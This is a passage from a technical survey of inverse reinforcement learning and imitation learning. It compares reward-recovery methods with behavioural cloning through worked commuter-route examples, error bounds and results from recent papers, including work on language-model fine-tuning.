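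FILTER, a practical algorithm, starts some episodes from states in the expert demonstrations and the rest from the ordinary starting states. With 25 demonstrations per task, it found strong policies faster than an improved version of GAIL on four of five simulated tasks. Resetting to expert states half the time worked best for walking and running, and resetting every time worked best in mazes, where exploration is harder. However, the mixture has few theoretical guarantees, and such resets are rarely possible outside a simulator.

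Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed the need for resets by asking less of the inner loop. After the first gradient step in the second commuter's example, the weights were −0.120 per minute and +0.013 per turn. Leaving out the entropy bonus, the best route under that temporary reward is the shortcut, at −0.95, while the commuter's own mix of routes averages −1.12. A full inner loop would search for the −0.95. Ren and colleagues prove that −1.12 is enough, provided the learner keeps up with the expert on average as the reward changes:

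$$J(\pi_E, r) - J(\bar\pi, r) \le \frac{\text{Reg}_\pi}{N} + \frac{T\,\text{Reg}_f}{N}$$

Here $J$ is the total reward under the true reward $r$, and $\bar\pi$ is a mixture of the policies from $N$ rounds. $\text{Reg}_\pi$ is the learner's summed shortfall against the expert under the temporary rewards, and $\text{Reg}_f$ measures how far those rewards were from the ones that would have made the shortfall largest. The result holds because the learner's shortfall under the true reward, which is one of the candidates, can't exceed its shortfall under the worst candidate. If the reward updates come close to that worst case and the learner's shortfall under those rewards is small, the learner must also do nearly as well as the expert under the true reward.

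They built two algorithms on this result. One fits its value function to a mixture of expert and learner data, and the other fits a model of the environment to the same kind of mixture. Both needed far fewer interactions than standard methods on continuous-control tasks and consistently outperformed FILTER. Their theoretical guarantees, however, are weaker than those for resets.

Mixing expert data into training shows the learner a good path, but the learner may still try every other path to find out that they are bad. In *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Swamy and colleagues (2024) use offline reinforcement learning algorithms, designed for learning from a fixed dataset, in the inner loop. These algorithms assign low values to actions that don't appear in the data. The learner still collects some new data, so it can learn to recover from its own mistakes.

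Wu and colleagues tried four such algorithms on four simulated robots and counted the iterations until the learner held 90% of the expert's performance. In 14 of the 16 combinations, the algorithm needed fewer iterations than soft actor-critic with expert data added. The largest gain was on a two-legged walker, where one algorithm needed 6 iterations instead of 597. Two algorithms were slower on the "half-cheetah", at 150 and 180 iterations against 92. The researchers used a single learning rate for soft actor-critic on all four robots but varied the rates for the offline algorithms, so some of the gain may come from tuning. Tuning less easily explains the maze result, in which a pessimistic learner reached 97% of expert performance and soft actor-critic reached 21%.

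Pessimism and expert resets both assume that the learner can do what the expert did, but a robot with shorter legs than the expert, for example, may not be able to. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) uses an earlier lower bound to show that no efficient method can work in every such case. Even a learner that can query the expert's exact value of any action may need queries in proportion to the number of candidate policies, which can be as large as $2^T$.

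They then add a condition. At the states the expert visits, they compare the improvement available from the best possible actions with the improvement available from policies the learner can carry out. Let $\epsilon_\Pi$ be the largest gap between the two, over all candidate rewards and current policies. Their algorithm, GUITAR, has a shortfall of at most

$$T\epsilon_\Pi + T^2\epsilon + T\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{R}|}{N}}$$

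where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate rewards. Better policy search reduces the second term and more rounds reduce the third, but no amount of computation reduces the first. That term grows linearly with the horizon only if $\epsilon_\Pi$ stays roughly constant, and in general $\epsilon_\Pi$ can be as large as $T$.

The theory also suggests resetting the learner to states that it can reach itself. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues tested this with their method, GUITAR, in a maze where the expert's route was blocked and the learner had to find another. GUITAR was the only interactive method that solved the maze. It also learned faster than standard methods when the robot's limb lengths and joint ranges differed from the expert's. But the reset states in these experiments came from the best policy the learner could have, and in practice anyone with that policy would already have solved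 the problem. Data from a mediocre robot of the same build is a more realistic source, though the theory predicts that it will help less if it covers fewer of the states that the best feasible policy visits.

All these guarantees are about the policy. The inner loop needs rewards that expose differences between the learner and the expert, but none of the theorems implies that any of them resembles what the expert wanted. Swamy and colleagues expect FILTER to keep the usual ability to transfer rewards between problems, but their experiments measure only the policy's performance.

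### Reading the reward off a value function

The soft Bellman equations can also run in reverse. Given a value $Q(s,a)$ for every action, and the soft value $V(s)$ of each state that follows from it, the reward must be

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s,a]$$

IQ-Learn (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) searches over $Q$ instead of rewards. Each candidate $Q$ determines its optimal policy, $\exp(Q-V)$, so the method doesn't need to solve a planning problem.

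It helps to see what this search maximises. The MaxEnt objective is the expert's total reward minus the value of the best soft policy. Substituting the formula for the reward makes most of the $V$ terms cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}_E\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\right] - \mathbb{E}[V(s_0)] = \mathbb{E}_E\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)\big)\right]$$

The right-hand side is the discounted log-probability of the recorded actions. If this were the whole objective, IQ-Learn would be a form of behavioural cloning. IQ-Learn also penalises the implied rewards, and this penalty connects the values of successive states.

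Without such a penalty, many values of $Q$ give the same policy but different rewards. Suppose again that the second commuter first chooses between the main road and a turn-off. The fitted rewards are −8.05 for the main road, 0 for turning off, and then −8.27 for the shortcut or −9.66 for the riverside road. Adding 3 to both $Q$ values at the junction after the turn-off leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. The implied reward for turning off becomes −3, and those for the two roads become −5.27 and −6.66, so every route keeps the same total reward.

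Then the city opens a link road that reaches the same junction in one minute, without using the turn-off. With that minute valued at −0.805, the original rewards predict that 18% of trips will use the link. The altered rewards predict 82%, because the link avoids the −3. Both forecasts are consistent with the old record. A reward built from minutes and turns avoids this problem because it can't assign −3 to a turn-off that takes no time.

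Swamy and colleagues object to value functions more generally. A value depends on where actions lead, so the learner has to learn the environment's dynamics and then subtract their effect to get the reward. If the demonstrations come from cars with different handling, it isn't clear that one set of values can fit them all. Zeng and colleagues add that an approximate $Q$ doesn't satisfy the soft Bellman equation exactly, so its errors carry over into the recovered reward.

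These objections matter less if the goal is only to imitate. Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*, give what they believe is the first rigorous guarantee for methods that learn values from expert data. They use the objective

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, Q) = \mathbb{E}_E\big[Q(s,a) - Q(s,\pi)\big]$$

where $Q(s,\pi)$ is the average value of the actions that $\pi$ would choose. If $Q$ is the true value function of $\pi$, this is exactly how far $\pi$ falls short of the expert. A policy that keeps $\mathcal{L}$ small for every candidate $Q$ must therefore be nearly as good as the expert. Apart from regularisation, IQ-Learn has the same objective, but it solves for the policy first, which leaves a function of $Q$ that can be jagged and hard to optimise. Moulin and colleagues update the policy gradually and choose the worst-case $Q$ at each step.

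Their guarantee requires the values of every policy to be linear in $d$ known features, but the expert's policy needn't be simple. The number of samples needed then grows as $d/\epsilon^2$. For more general value functions, it grows as $1/\epsilon^4$, and the worst-case $Q$ may be hard to compute. On three standard control tasks, the method did about as well as IQ-Learn. It outputs a policy. The $Q$ at each step is the one that best separates the expert from the current policy, so it isn't an estimate of the expert's values.

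Successor-feature matching, which Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues published in 2025, learns a value function for each feature, called a successor feature. Each successor feature predicts how much of its feature the policy will accumulate from a given state. If the commuter chooses randomly at each junction so that the three routes are equally likely, the predictions at the start are 10 minutes and 0.33 turns. The recorded averages differ from these by −0.6 minutes and +0.067 turns, the same values as the MaxEnt gradient at zero weights. The learner treats these differences as reward weights and updates its policy directly to reduce them. Training has no adversary to destabilise it, but the weights are zero once the features match, so no reward remains.

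### Recovering a reward without a loop

*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (September 2026) does return a reward. It starts from a diffusion policy, a neural network that produces actions by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. In training, this network learns which way to nudge an action to make it more like the expert's. That direction is the gradient of $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ with respect to the action. If the expert is exactly soft-optimal, then $\log\pi = (Q-V)/\tau$, where $\tau$ is a constant that sets how random the expert is. $V$ doesn't depend on the action, so

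$$\nabla_a Q(s,a) = \tau\,\nabla_a\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

The first stage fits a $Q$ with these gradients, requires the expert's actions to score higher than slightly altered versions of them, and then estimates $V$. The gradients show how actions compare within a state but not how good the state is, so $Q$ could be off by a different amount in each state, as at the commuter's junction. The second stage estimates these offsets by setting the value of final states to zero and keeping the implied rewards small. The third stage subtracts the discounted value of the next state from $Q$ to get the reward. Each stage runs once on stored data.

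The researchers tested the method on three mazes, a robot arm doing kitchen tasks, a robot hand turning a pen, and Push-T, a task in which a T-shaped block is pushed into place. They compared it with eight other methods, including AIRL, IQ-Learn and the online and offline versions of Zeng and colleagues' method. Including the time to train the diffusion policy, the new method took 0.4 to 1.9 hours per task, 1.7 to 3.2 times faster than the fastest of the others. It produces a reward, so anyone who wants behaviour still has to run reinforcement learning once at the end.

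The recovered rewards had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true ones, compared with 0.69 for the online single-loop method, 0.66 for AIRL and 0.53 for IQ-Learn. In the largest maze the correlation was 0.84, but a policy trained on the recovered reward reached the goal only 31% of the time. Performance also depended on the margin between expert actions and their altered versions. In the smallest maze, halving or doubling the margin cut the success rate from 98% to about 60%.

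The method depends heavily on the assumption that the expert is exactly soft-optimal. Suppose a driver's steering angles in some state follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $\tau$ fixed, the method infers a penalty for deviating from the average angle that is proportional to $1/\sigma^2$, so a driver with half the standard deviation appears to care four times as much about the exact angle. The method also requires continuous actions, so it doesn't apply to a choice between three roads.

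The developers acknowledge they can't verify how the experts in their robot-manipulation datasets chose actions. In a separate test, they changed the baseline behaviour against which the method measures the expert's preferences. This lowered the score from 285 to 208 on a swimming task but raised it from 3,414 to 3,868 on a hopping task. No one can tell from demonstrations alone which baseline is right.

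### Rewards under changed dynamics

Zeng and colleagues tested directly whether a learned reward works in a new environment, because its correlation with the true reward in the original environment doesn't show whether it will. They used a setup from the AIRL paper, in which the demonstration came from a simulated ant and the learner had to control an ant with two disabled legs. In one version, each method learned a reward on the original ant, and the researchers then trained the disabled ant on that reward. In the other, each method ran its whole learning process on the disabled ant, using the original ant's demonstration. The comparison also included f-IRL, which learns a reward on states by matching how often the expert visits them.

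| Method | Reward learned on the original ant | Demonstration reused on the disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| IQ-Learn | −1.0 | −11.8 |
| AIRL | 130.3 | −5.4 |
| f-IRL | 156.5 | 188.9 |
| Single-loop maximum likelihood | 187.7 | 221.5 |
| Training on the true reward | 320.2 | 320.2 |

IQ-Learn's reward was useless on the new body, as its critics predicted. The single-loop method's reward did best, with 59% of the score that the true reward produced. It depended only on states, so it was less likely to encode the original ant's way of moving. But both f-IRL and the single-loop method did better when they started again from the old demonstration than when they reused the reward they had learned from it. This counts against the claim that the reward is the most portable part of what a demonstration teaches. GUITAR's experiments with altered limbs also belong in this second category, because the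 learner trained on the new body from the start.

This evidence comes from one robot and one demonstration, in a test run by the winning method's developers. The loop-free method might do as well, but its developers didn't test it under changed dynamics, and the way it chooses the offsets between states is a reason for caution. On present evidence, the best choice for a changed environment is an explicit reward that depends only on states, learned by maximum likelihood. Learning it is slow, however. In the loop-free paper's timings, the online single-loop method took 9.5 to 18.5 hours per task.

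## Whether recovering a reward beats copying actions

Behavioural cloning avoids all of this cost. It looks directly for the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable:

$$\max_\pi\; \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi(a^i_t\mid s^i_t)$$

Here $n$ is the number of demonstrations and $T$ the number of steps in each. Copying actions is ordinary supervised learning, so it needs no simulator, transition probabilities or inner loop. For the second commuter, it means recording that 50% of trips use the main road, 40% the shortcut and 10% the riverside road. The MaxEnt fit gives exactly the same forecast but takes much more work.

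Cloning also scales easily with more recordings and a larger network, because the learner never has to act during training. Language models are the most successful example, since pretraining on human text is cloning with each next word as the action. So those who want to infer a reward need to show that doing so works better than cloning.

### How errors compound

Like a learner that always starts from expert states, a cloned policy has no training in the states its own mistakes lead to. Suppose a trip passes $T$ junctions and the policy picks a wrong turn at a fraction $\epsilon$ of the junctions on the demonstrator's roads. Suppose also that once it leaves those roads, every later choice is wrong. The expected number of wrong choices is

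$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-\epsilon)^t\right]\approx\frac{\epsilon T^2}{2}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.001$, that is 4.9 wrong choices on a trip with 100 junctions and 18.8 on a trip with 200. A policy that gets back on the route after each mistake makes $\epsilon T$ wrong choices, which is 0.1 on the shorter trip and 0.2 on the longer one.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the general bounds. If each step costs at most 1, a cloned policy with error rate $\epsilon$ in the demonstrator's states has an extra cost of at most $T^2\epsilon$ over $T$ steps, and on some problems the extra cost does grow that fast. If the policy instead has error rate $\epsilon$ in the states it reaches itself, the extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if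 the demonstrator then takes over. For a driver who can turn round at the next corner, $u$ is small, but if a wrong turn leads onto a motorway with no exits, $u$ can be as large as $T$, which makes the second bound the same as the first.

Their algorithm, DAgger, reduces errors in those states by letting the learner act and asking the demonstrator what they would have done at each point. An inner loop of reinforcement learning also trains the learner in the states it reaches itself, but doesn't need the demonstrator to be present. This is the standard argument for inferring a reward, and *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) repeats it.

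### When the quadratic growth does not arise

The calculation above kept the error rate at one in 1,000 as the trips got longer. But longer trips also contain more recorded choices, which should make the error rate fall. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that under certain conditions it falls fast enough to remove the quadratic growth. If total rewards lie between 0 and $R$ and the learner chooses among $|\Pi|$ candidate policies, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the cloned policy's shortfall is at most

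$$\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The horizon $T$ doesn't appear explicitly in the bound. When each step is worth at most 1, $R$ equals $T$ and the shortfall grows linearly with $T$. The proof bounds the chance that the learner ever departs from the demonstrator's path during a trip. That chance shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ however long the trip is, and a departure can reduce the total reward by at most $R$.

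The result requires the learner to maximise log-probability, as in the formula at the start of this section, rather than minimise the number of wrong actions. It also requires a deterministic demonstrator, a class of policies that includes the demonstrator's own, and one set of parameters for all time steps. If the policy has separate parameters for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ grows with $T$ and the quadratic growth returns. Nearly all practical systems share parameters across steps. Foster and colleagues cloned experts on a simulated two-legged robot and an Atari game and found that the normalised shortfall did not grow with the horizon.

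Requiring a deterministic demonstrator fits poorly with the maximum-entropy model, which assumes that demonstrators vary their choices. With a random demonstrator and a reward at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow as $T^2$. However, Foster and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for every imitation algorithm, including those that can act in the environment and query the expert, so inferring a reward wouldn't help in those worst cases either.

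The learner may also be unable to represent the demonstrator's policy, for example because it sees only the current road while the driver remembers the whole trip. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, show that errors can then grow with the sequence length $T$, even when the learner can represent a good policy. If the closest policy it can represent is at squared distance $\epsilon^2$ from the demonstrator's, log-probability training can end up at a squared distance proportional to $\epsilon^2T$. Changing the per-step loss cannot remove this growth. A different kind of estimator could, but it takes too much computation to be practical.

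Robots with continuous actions can do much worse, because their errors can grow exponentially. A steering error that grows by 10% at each step is almost 14,000 times larger after 100 steps. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that this can happen even when the expert is smooth and deterministic and the system damps out disturbances by itself. The demonstrations don't reveal the dynamics precisely enough, so a correction that stabilises one plausible system destabilises another. The result covers any learner that outputs a smooth, simple policy from expert data alone.

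Inverse reinforcement learning without further interaction can still suffer from compounding error, so recovering a reward isn't enough to prevent it. The learner also has to practise in the environment, using the reward as its goal. Some changes to behaviour cloning also reduce the error. Simchowitz and colleagues found that diffusion policies drifted less than a standard network on a deliberately difficult system, and that committing to four or eight actions at a time helped further. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies committing to several actions at a time, along with demonstrations that cover more of the space around the expert's path.

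### New goals, new dynamics and a reward one can read

The case for recovering a reward is stronger when conditions change. Once the roadworks on the main road begin, the cloned policy still predicts 50%, 40% and 10%, but the fitted reward predicts that most trips will move to the shortcut. Collecting more data from before the roadworks would not correct the cloned policy's forecast.

Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026), in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, apply this idea to new goals. Their agent first practises reaching many states, with no demonstrations or rewards. It then sees a single demonstration $\tau$, infers which goal $g$ the demonstrator was heading for, and uses the skills it already has to get there. The inference follows the maximum-entropy model:

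$$P(g\mid\tau)\;\propto\;P(g)\,\frac{\exp\left(\sum_t r_g(s_t,a_t)\right)}{Z_g}$$

Dividing by $Z_g$ corrects for how easy each goal is to reach. Many drivers pass through a busy interchange on the way to somewhere else, so passing through it is weak evidence that a driver wants to be there. Wantlin and colleagues prove that one earlier method, which leaves out this correction, systematically misidentifies the demonstrator's policy. Their own method outperformed earlier methods of imitating from one demonstration without retraining, on both goal-reaching tasks and tasks with other rewards.

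This supports transfer between goals in a familiar environment. Transfer to new dynamics has weaker support, given the mixed results with the disabled ant.

A reward can also be short enough to read. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) learn a reward for language-model responses from a small set of measured features, by training a simple classifier to separate demonstrations from the model's own responses. The reward improved results whether or not the models had already learned to copy the demonstrations. Someone could check this kind of reward for an unwanted preference, such as one for long answers, which would be hard to find in a policy with billions of parameters. But a readable weight can still be an artefact, like the lane weights in Abbeel and Ng's driving simulation.

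### Language models as a test

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe this as a decision process in which the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. The dynamics are known and deterministic, as in route planning on a road map, and only the reward is unknown. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains an existing model to reproduce example responses, is behavioural cloning in this process.

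Exact planning is infeasible for text generation, even though the dynamics are known. The backward pass on a road map is fast because different routes meet at the same junction, but adding tokens to two different texts of the same length never makes them identical. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens, so learners have to sample.

When developers train a language model on a reward, they usually penalise it for moving too far from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, often the model they started with. For a prompt $x$ and response $y$, the objective is

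$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The argument behind the soft Bellman equations also solves this problem:

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}$$

If the reference policy is uniform, this is the maximum-entropy formula with rewards divided by $\beta$. Otherwise, the reward adjusts probabilities that are already uneven. For example, if the second commuter's habits are the reference and the riverside road gets an added reward of 1, the road's share rises from 10% to 23% with $\beta = 1$ and to 45% with $\beta = 0.5$.

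*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) shows that fitting this model to demonstrations gives the familiar gradient, the demonstrated responses minus the model's own, divided by $\beta$. The fitted reward therefore describes only how the demonstrators differ from the reference model. If the reference model already writes as the demonstrators do, a constant reward fits perfectly, however much the demonstrators care about what they write.

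### Experiments on fine-tuning

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared supervised fine-tuning with IQ-Learn and GAIL on T5 and PaLM 2 models, the largest with 3 billion parameters. They rewrote IQ-Learn's objective as the loss

$$\lambda\big(V(s)+\log\pi(a\mid s)-\gamma V(s')\big)^2-\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

averaged over the recorded steps. The second term is behavioural cloning, and the first is IQ-Learn's penalty on the implied rewards, which disappears when $\lambda$ is zero. This version of IQ-Learn trains entirely on stored examples.

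On English-to-German translation with 285 million examples, IQ-Learn scored 34.6 and supervised fine-tuning scored 32.3 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. IQ-Learn also brought small gains on summarisation and school mathematics, and its responses were more varied. GAIL was harder to train. With T5, it had to start from a model already trained with supervised fine-tuning, and with PaLM 2, the researchers struggled to stabilise it.

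The table gives the time per training step in milliseconds.

| | T5-base | T5-large | T5-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 189 | 422 | 1,031 |
| IQ-Learn on stored data | 196 | 606 | 1,355 |
| GAIL, before sampling | 451 | 1,064 | 1,410 |
| Sampling new responses | 443 | 1,345 | 1,823 |

Training with IQ-Learn on stored data takes between 4% and 44% longer than supervised fine-tuning. If the model also has to write new responses during training, a step takes three to almost five times as long. The extra time improved accuracy little. In the translation experiment, the best settings with the model's own responses mixed in scored 34.5, no better than stored data alone. In a separate test on school mathematics, the mixture did make responses more varied.

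Practising on its own responses helped the model much less than we would expect if compounding errors were the main problem. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest this is because a model can't delete a token, so it can't return to the state it was in before a mistake. They tested the idea in a small artificial environment, where practice raised the success rate by over 11% when the agent could return to its path. When it couldn't, the difference was within the margin of error.

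Cai and colleagues used only example answers to train models to reason. Their method, RARO, uses one model as both policy and critic. The policy reasons through a question and answers it, and the critic tries to tell that answer from the expert's. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, a 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 13.7 percentage points over methods that learn without an answer checker, such as supervised fine-tuning. A 7-billion-parameter model gained 8.2 points on a broad set of mathematics problems and 19.1 points in its win rate against expert poems, as judged by GPT-5.

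The comparison mixes the effect of learning a reward with the effect of reasoning, because the supervised baseline learned to give the expert's answer directly, while RARO could develop its own reasoning first. Copying can't easily do the same, because the expert's reasoning is missing from the data and there are far too many possible chains of reasoning to sum over. A second baseline added reasoning written by the untrained model, but that reasoning may have been poor. The result shows that a learned reward is useful when the data leave out the steps that led to the answer, but it is weaker evidence about cases where every step is recorded.

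In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) train a model using a separate judge, which estimates the probability that an answer came from the reference set. The judge sees the question and the answer but not the reasoning, and its estimate is the model's only reward. On a version of Countdown in which the model edits a small program, supervised fine-tuning reached about 45%. With a 32-billion-parameter judge, the new method overtook training on exact correctness checks after 4,000 steps. However, Bou and colleagues trained their method for longer than the methods they compared it with, so the comparison is not at equal compute. Each step also updates the judge, which may be much larger than the model being trained.

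### Whether judging is easier than generating

It is puzzling that a detour through a reward should help at all. The reward comes from the same demonstrations that cloning uses, so it can't contain more information than they do. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that in idealised conditions the detour changes nothing. In one method they analyse, training raises the log-probability of the demonstrations and lowers that of the model's own samples. The second adjustment averages to zero:

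$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y) = \nabla\sum_y\pi(y) = 0$$

This leaves the gradient of supervised fine-tuning. The second commuter is a small example, because a reward with two weights does not restrict the split among three routes.

Swamy and colleagues argue that recovering a reward helps when judging behavior is easier than generating it. In a maze, a few examples are enough to learn that good paths reach the exit without going through walls, whereas a policy has to specify the right direction in every cell. If a simple reward fits the data, the learner can find it from fewer examples and then consider only policies that are optimal for some simple reward. Reinforcement learning finds the policy using computation rather than more data. The Pittsburgh model fits this description because it uses 22 weights instead of a separate policy for every destination.

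They tested the argument on summarisation, using preferences between pairs of summaries rather than demonstrations. Training with a learned reward beat training directly on the preferences by 10 to 12 points in win rate. They then made judging no easier than generating, in two ways. First, they limited summaries to two words, and the gain fell to about one point. Second, they scored summaries by overlap with a particular human summary. A judge would have to know that summary, and anyone who knew it could write it out, so the gain disappeared. These are good tests because the argument predicted both failures.

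The experiments with demonstrations fit the argument less well. RARO's gain on Countdown is consistent with it, since checking a sum is much easier than finding one. But RARO also gained 8.2 points on mathematics problems that Cai and colleagues chose partly because checking an answer often means solving the problem from scratch. Bou and colleagues' method also matched training with exact checks at converting a written description of a molecule into its chemical formula, where a judge would seem to need to count the atoms, which is the whole task.

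One reply is that a judge can help the model improve without checking everything, for example by detecting that a product is far too large or that a formula has no oxygen. As the model stops making obvious mistakes, the judge has to learn to detect subtler ones. That would also explain why larger judges helped Bou and colleagues, whereas Swamy and colleagues found that a reward model much smaller than the policy did just as well for summaries. The reply is plausible, but it makes the argument harder to refute, because almost any task has some errors that are easy to spot.

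IQ-Learn learns a value function, and Swamy and colleagues point out that this is effectively learning the policy. It never finds a reward function simpler than the policy, so on their account it should have no advantage over cloning. Yet it gained 2.3 BLEU points on translation without sampling any new responses. A better explanation is that its penalty prevents overfitting. Supervised fine-tuning overfitted on the translation task and on the smallest summarisation datasets, while IQ-Learn did not overfit on those summarisation datasets. A simpler reward function is therefore only one of the reasons why inverse methods can beat copying.

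Most of these gains are in the policy, and they don't require the reward to describe what the writers wanted. Bou and colleagues' judge, like GAIL's classifier, gives a weaker signal as the model approaches the reference answers. Wulfmeier and colleagues compared the learned rewards with standard measures of quality on the model's own responses. The rank correlation was 0.64 for one measure of summary quality and 0.43 for translation, compared with about zero for rewards derived from supervised fine-tuning. For school mathematics it was only 0.17, so a response that scored well under the learned reward was only slightly more likely to be correct.

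## Where the reward features come from

The second commuter's reward is easy to read because someone decided in advance to count minutes and awkward turns. The maximum-entropy formulation requires these features as input, and the matching guarantee fails if the true reward depends on anything else.

Suppose the learner has no record of turns. It still has to match the commuter's average of 9.4 minutes, now with a single weight. Let $x = \exp(-2\theta_{\text{min}})$ be the factor by which saving two minutes raises a route's probability. The shortcut, main road and riverside road then have probabilities in the ratio $x : 1 : 1/x$. The commuter's average is 0.6 minutes below the main road's 10, so

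$$2\cdot\frac{x - 1/x}{x + 1 + 1/x} = 0.6$$

The solution is $x = 1.594$, which makes the weight −0.233 per minute. With turns on the list, it was −0.805.

| Route | Minutes | Awkward turns | Actual share | Forecast from time alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 10 | 0 | 50% | 31.0% |
| Shortcut | 8 | 1 | 40% | 49.5% |
| Riverside road | 12 | 0 | 10% | 19.5% |

The model now predicts that the shortcut is the most likely route, though the commuter takes it on only 40% of trips. Without a feature for turns, the model can account for the commuter often passing up the fastest road only by giving time a small weight. The predicted average time still matches the observed average exactly and the gradient is zero, so the fitting procedure doesn't reveal the error.

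The error grows when the map changes. Suppose the city opens a road that takes seven minutes and has three awkward turns. The two-feature reward predicts that 2% of trips will use it, and the time-only reward predicts 38%. A planner that maximised the time-only reward would send the commuter that way every day. Under the two-feature reward, that is as bad as adding 3.8 minutes to each trip on the main road.

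A more flexible formula can't make up for features missing from the list. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, point out that any finite set of features restricts the rewards a learner can represent, whether it combines them with a weighted sum or a neural network. A network that received only minutes could reproduce all three shares, but its reward function would imply that the commuter prefers a ten-minute drive to an eight-minute one.

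### Features chosen by engineers

The Pittsburgh researchers could take their 22 features largely from a database of road types, speeds and lanes. Robots rarely have such a database. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write that engineers usually process the raw data, for example by segmenting an image, and then define distances and other measurements by hand. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues add that a single feature can take long trial and error, and that even experts can't list everything a user might care about. For example, the designer of a household robot doesn't know which of the owner's possessions are fragile.

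In return, the learner needs few demonstrations and the result is easy to interpret. Under the commuter's weights, an awkward turn counts as much as 2.28 minutes of travel, and an engineer who finds this implausible can check the data on turns or look for a missing feature.

Short feature lists can still compete with neural networks when data are scarce. In *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026) used ceiling-level camera recordings of visitors' paths through a ceramics gallery at the Los Angeles County Museum of Art. They chose 15 features, consisting of the visitor's distance to each of 13 exhibits and the visitor's two coordinates. Their reward is highest when these features match a learned set of ideal values, and it falls with distance from that ideal, measured in a curved space. They trained on 18 paths and tested on four. Simulated visits from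 this 15-parameter reward stayed closer to the real paths than those from a neural network with 1,601 parameters.

The experiment used only four test paths. The network also received the same 15 features, so the result supports compact formulas more than it supports choosing features by hand. The best-performing reward included interactions between exhibits, where the effect of being near one depended on the distance to another. A linear reward can't represent these interactions unless someone adds a feature for each combination.

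### Features built from demonstrations

A designer who doesn't know which measurements matter could include all of them and rely on the learned weights to discount the irrelevant ones. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) tested this on a simulated highway with many irrelevant features. One demonstrator drove fast but did not speed in the right-hand lane. Separate weights for speed and lane can't represent that rule, because the penalty applies only to speeding in that lane.

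"Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning" introduces FIRL, an algorithm that builds logical conjunctions such as "fast and in the right lane" from simpler features and keeps those that help to explain the demonstrations. The paper compares FIRL with maximum margin planning and with Abbeel and Ng's method on a new stretch of highway.

| Method | Actions predicted wrongly | Average speed |
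|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | – | 2.41 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 2.31 |
| Maximum margin planning | 27.0% | 1.07 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% | 1.05 |
| Random baseline | 42.7% | 1.05 |

The speeds are more informative than the error rates. Both linear methods produced cars that drove at close to the minimum speed of 1, so they did not imitate the fast driver well. Levine and colleagues also tried a version of maximum margin planning that constructs new features but doesn't discard irrelevant ones. It got 27.2% of actions wrong, so constructing features helped only when the learner could also discard some.

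FIRL assumes that the demonstrator behaves optimally. Given imperfect demonstrations, it can build an overly complicated reward under which every mistake was the right choice. Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2011), avoid this by keeping the MaxEnt model of behaviour and replacing only the weighted sum. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and theirs favours rewards that vary smoothly with the features. The expected similarity between the rewards of two states with features $\phi$ and $\phi'$ is

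$$k(\phi,\phi') = c\,\exp\Big(-\tfrac12\sum_j \lambda_j(\phi_j - \phi'_j)^2\Big)$$

The learner fits the relevance $\lambda_j$ of each feature along with the rewards. If $\lambda_j$ is zero, two states that differ only in feature $j$ must have the same reward. A large $\lambda_j$ lets the reward change quickly with that feature.

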